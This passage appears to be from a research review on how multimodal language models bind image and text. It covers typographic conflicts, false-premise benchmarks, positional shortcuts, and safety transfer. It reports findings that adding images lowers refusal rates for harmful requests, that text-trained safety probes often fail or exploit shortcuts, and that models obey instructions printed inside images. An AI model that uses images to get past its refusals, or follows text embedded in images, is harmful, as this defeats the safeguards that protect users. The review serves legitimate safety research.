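Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave a similar test to seven recent models, including GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They showed each model a line drawing of a cat with the word "DOG" over it and asked it to name the animal. The models answered without reasoning first, 50 times in English and 50 in Chinese. Six of the seven said "Dog" every time in both languages. The seventh, Grok 4 Fast, said "Cat" in 12 of its English trials but never in Chinese.

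The trials all used one picture, so they show how consistent the models were, not how often written words override objects in general. Zheng and colleagues also note that the drawing had little detail and that a more realistic picture might have changed some models' answers. The sparse outline is weaker evidence of a cat than the printed letters are of a word, so a model that bound everything correctly could still say "Dog" if it gave more weight to the clearer cue. Testing the same drawing without the word, and a photograph of a cat with it, would help to distinguish this from a binding failure.

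The drawing and the word both reach the model as pixels, so the conflict is within the image rather than between an image and a text input. To answer correctly, the model has to treat "DOG" as a word written on the picture, not as a fact about the animal. Another picture in the same benchmark showed four buttons and an instruction to select B, while the prompt asked for a random choice. Most models usually chose B, although Kimi K2.5 avoided it when the prompt was in English. The models may not keep track of where the words came from, but the researchers had access only to the models' answers.

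### Questions with false premises

Sometimes the question contradicts the image. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces MMMC, a benchmark of such questions made by altering questions about photographs. It has three types of conflict. In an object conflict, the question mentions something that isn't in the picture, such as a fish's fins when the picture shows a hummingbird. In an attribute conflict, the question wrongly describes an object that is there, for example by calling a green apple red. In a relationship conflict, the question gets the relation between objects wrong, for example by placing a cat on the table when it is on the floor. The model should point out the mistake, and a response that accepts the false premise counts as a hallucination.

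The researchers tried three remedies: telling the models to check whether the image contained what the question mentioned, fine-tuning them on 10,000 examples with correct answers, and using reinforcement learning on 1,000 examples to reward answers that matched the correct one in meaning. The table shows the share of responses that GPT-4o judged to contain hallucinations. Llama-3.3-70B also judged the responses, but its scores are a less independent test because it supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning.

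| Model | Unchanged | Prompt to check | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.0% | 57.0% | Not tested | Not tested |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6% | 69.5% | 70.3% | 57.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6% | 84.7% | 52.3% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0% | 50.0% | 42.8% | 31.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6% | 60.0% | 32.8% | 16.8% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0% | 37.4% | 32.0% | 20.5% |

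Prompting clearly helped two models but made the smallest one much worse. Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rates, though it was less stable than fine-tuning. InstructBLIP's results varied widely between runs, and during training it began producing long, repetitive text. It also lost about three quarters of its performance on two ordinary benchmarks.

Every question in MMMC has a false premise, so a model could score well by learning to object to everything. Qwen2-VL-7B probably didn't learn to do this, because its performance on most ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

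The three conflict types differ in how much binding they require. A model can tell that there is no fish from a list of the objects in the picture. But if a picture contains a green apple and a red cup, only a model that binds colours to objects can tell that "the red apple" is wrong. GPT-4o hallucinated on 50% of object conflicts, 66% of attribute conflicts and 74% of relationship conflicts, as we would expect if binding were weak. But the rates could also rise in this order because a question sounds more plausible when it is about an object that is in the picture. Comparing attribute conflicts in which the wrong colour appears elsewhere in the picture with those in which it doesn't would help separate the two explanations.

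### A binding shortcut that images corrected

Buzeta and colleagues studied a text task in which the rule a model uses to bind is easier to identify. The model reads a description such as "red circle, green triangle", then reads that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B. Asked which item goes with red, it should answer A. They trained a small 12-layer transformer on lists of up to eight objects until it answered perfectly. On longer lists, of up to 32 objects, its accuracy averaged 37.2%.

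The model had learned to match positions in the list. It linked "red" to the first object in the description and, separately, linked "circle" to the same object, then chose the item assigned to the circle without having to represent a red circle. Probes supported this account, since they could barely decode an object's colour from the token for its shape. The positions act much like the order tags that Feng and Steinhardt found in language models. They work well for positions the model has seen in training, but training on lists of eight objects doesn't cover the twentieth position.

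The researchers then replaced the descriptions with images of the coloured shapes, still showing at most eight objects. They used three fixed image encoders. The model trained first on images alone, then on a mixture of 20% image tasks and 80% text tasks. Its accuracy on long text lists rose to 69.5%, averaged over 12 runs.

This model bound by content. It copied the colour into the token for the shape, so the token represented a red circle, and later tokens used the colour or the shape to find the item. To check whether each model matched by place or by content, Buzeta and colleagues made pairs of prompts for which the two methods would give different answers, then patched activations from one prompt into the other. In the last layer, the text-only model relied almost entirely on place, while the image-trained models relied mainly on content.

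One hypothesis is that images discourage models from using position as a shortcut, because an object can appear anywhere in a picture and its location doesn't reveal which item goes with it. But location must sometimes help with binding, since larger VLMs use position IDs to find objects.

A simpler explanation is that each image adds many tokens, which gives the model practice with longer sequences. To test this, the researchers spread the text out with filler tokens that the model couldn't attend to.

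| Training | Accuracy on longer lists |
|---|---|
| Text only | 37.2% |
| Text with filler | 57.5% |
| Images and text | 69.5% |
| Images and text, with filler | 83.6% |

Training with filler alone added about 20 points, so unfamiliar positions caused much of the problem. But when both models were trained with filler, the one also trained on images still scored 26 points higher.

This is strong evidence of shortcut learning and the closest thing to a direct test of misgeneralization through binding. The text-only model remained partly competent on long lists, where guessing would be right at most 11% of the time. However, the patching experiments, which showed which rule the model had learned, used lists of no more than eight objects. They don't show whether the model was still following that rule when it made mistakes on longer lists. If it was, its wrong answers should often be items near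 the correct position.

The evidence from larger models is weaker. Buzeta and colleagues compared three generations of Qwen language models with their vision-language versions on a two-step text task, such as finding the city of the person who likes oranges.

| Generation | Language model | Vision-language version | Change in ratio of content to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 | 30.6% | 30.8% | +0.116 |
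| Qwen2.5 | 34.5% | 39.9% | +0.064 |
| Qwen3 | 48.2% | 63.5% | +0.644 |

The last column shows how much more the vision-language version relied on content relative to place. The model with the largest shift also had the largest gain in accuracy, but Qwen2 shifted more than Qwen2.5 and hardly improved. The vision-language versions may also differ from the language models in other parts of their training.

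Learning from images doesn't help with every text task. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) found that the language models inside Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral were not significantly better than text-only counterparts at counting shapes described in text. Probes recovered about as much visual structure from the text-only models' activations as from those of the models trained on images.

### Whether safety training on text carries over

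Language models learn much of their safe behaviour from text, including when to refuse a request. If a VLM represented a request the same way with or without an image, it should refuse equally often in both cases. In *MMAligner*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same harmful requests as text alone and as text with an image. Adding an image lowered refusal rates by 22 to 41 percentage points, for example from 83% to 57% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 82% to 50% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

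Zhang and colleagues examined the activations of four open models to find out whether the models had lost the ability to refuse. They used text alone to make a steering vector that pointed from safe requests toward refused ones, then added it to the activations for harmless requests with images. The models refused 68% to 92% of these requests, but at most 18% when the researchers moved the activations the same distance in the opposite direction or at right angles to the vector. The mechanism learned from text therefore still worked, but harmful requests with images often didn't activate it strongly enough. In Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text-only requests passed the estimated threshold for refusal, compared with 43% of harmful requests with images.

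This explains where the refusal fails, but not why images weaken the signal. Poor binding between the request and the picture may be one reason. The models can't simply have missed what the request was about, since most of the answers that weren't refusals still addressed it.

Steering vectors for everyday concepts also transfer between text and images. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) tested three models that generate both. In UniAR, one of these models, vectors from text had 84% as much effect on images as vectors from images did. Vectors from images had 74% as much effect on text as vectors from text did. Vectors for emotion transferred best, while those for left versus right failed almost everywhere. The researchers made the image vectors by averaging over all the image tokens, which may have removed much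 of the information about location. *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that even in an ordinary VLM, vectors built from text in the base language model can influence how the VLM handles images.

Probes transfer less reliably. In *Internal Activation Revision* (2025), safety probes trained on text worked on new text, but nearly all of them did no better than guessing when the input included an image. *OmniGuard* (2025) had more success training a full safety classifier on three of four input types (text, images, video and sound) and testing it on the fourth. The classifier scored 79.4 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 81.8 on types it had been trained on. Training on several types may have taught it what they have in common, which a probe trained only on text cannot learn.

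A good score on a safety benchmark doesn't show that a model has combined the image with the request. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, found that probes could exploit shortcuts from a single input in all five public benchmarks they examined. They therefore built a test in which neither input was enough. Each group of four cases combined a safe and a hazardous scene with a request to describe and a request to act, and only the request to act in the hazardous scene was unsafe. For example, asking how to serve a dish is unsafe if the food is spoiled but harmless if it is fresh, and asking for a description is harmless either way. A probe had to rank the unsafe case first, and a probe that used only one input could succeed at most half the time.

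Probes on the models' joint activations succeeded 95.8% of the time for Qwen3-VL-8B and 93.0% for SmolVLM2-2.2B. But the researchers also had the models process the image and the request separately, then gave a probe both sets of activations side by side. This worked 93.0% and 85.9% of the time. A simple sum explains how. Give the hazardous scene one point and the request to act one point:

| | Request to describe | Request to act |
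|---|---|---|
| Safe scene | 0 | 1 |
| Hazardous scene | 1 | 2 |

The unsafe case ranks first even though nothing links the request to the scene. By contrast, adding up the features gives the same total for a red square and a blue circle as for a blue square and a red circle. The safety test requires both inputs, but a model that couples them loosely could still pass it.

Probes also generalized poorly. When Zhang and colleagues trained other probes on one public benchmark and tested them on another, the probes ranked a random unsafe case above a random safe one 48% to 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Moving the threshold for calling a case unsafe can't fix this, because it doesn't change the ranking.

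Moral judgements can also change with the form of the input. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same dilemmas as text, as captions the models wrote themselves, and as images that included the written description. With text, Llama-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when acting would sacrifice ten lives to save one, and about 60% of the time when it would sacrifice one to save ten. With images, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. Captions mostly gave the same pattern as text, so the models could extract the necessary information from the images.

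Yang and colleagues suggest that images trigger something like fast, intuitive thinking. The models might instead have failed to connect the numbers with the right groups of people, which would be a binding error. The experiment measured only the models' choices, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that audio models' refusals come from safety training on text, and that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken those refusals even when the audio encoder stays fixed. Fine-tuning data affects safety differently depending on the encoder's design, so results from one model may not hold for another.

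### When separate streams help

Stronger fusion can make a system less robust to a faulty sensor. Suppose a system locates an object by sight and sound, with a weight of 0.8 on sight, and a faulty camera shifts the visual estimate by 20 degrees without making it look less reliable. The combined estimate moves by 16 degrees, and the error can't be detected from that estimate alone. A system that also kept the two estimates separate could detect the disagreement and switch to sound.

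Fusion can create an error that neither input would cause alone. For example, a speech recogniser given the sound "ba" and video of someone saying "ga" might output "da", which matches neither. In audio-visual language models, one input can also cause false statements about the other. *Mitigating Cross-Modal Hallucinations by Correcting Modality Misrouting in Omnimodal LLMs* (2026) tests whether models report absent sounds suggested by the video or absent sights suggested by the audio.

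Some proposed remedies keep the inputs apart for longer or separate their effects afterwards. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) describes Fork-Merge Decoding, which processes sound and video separately in the early layers before merging them. In *OmniConfess* (2026), Rong, Luo and colleagues keep a model's answer fixed and change one input at a time to measure how much each word of the answer depends on that input. They report that this reduces hallucinations across text, images, audio and video. The method can only work if the model's answers depend on different inputs in different ways.

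Relying on one input protects a model only when the other is corrupted. *Do VLMs Have a Moral Backbone?* (2026) tested 23 vision-language models and found that misleading text changed their moral judgements much more often than altered images did. Some kinds of text frequently changed more than 60% of judgements. The researchers attribute this partly to the models' reliance on text, which makes altered images matter less.

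To benefit from separate streams, a model also has to detect which one is misleading it. *Beyond Text-Dominance* (2026) tested whether three models that accept images, sound and text carry internal signs of being misled, using questions whose correct answer was always "no". Probes that measured the influence of the interfering input predicted when a model would wrongly answer "yes". The probability that they ranked a hallucination above a correct answer averaged 0.94 on questions about objects in images and exceeded 0.72 on audio-visual questions. In the early layers, it was close to 0.5, the level expected by chance. The later layers therefore contained a sign of the error even when the model went on to answer wrongly.
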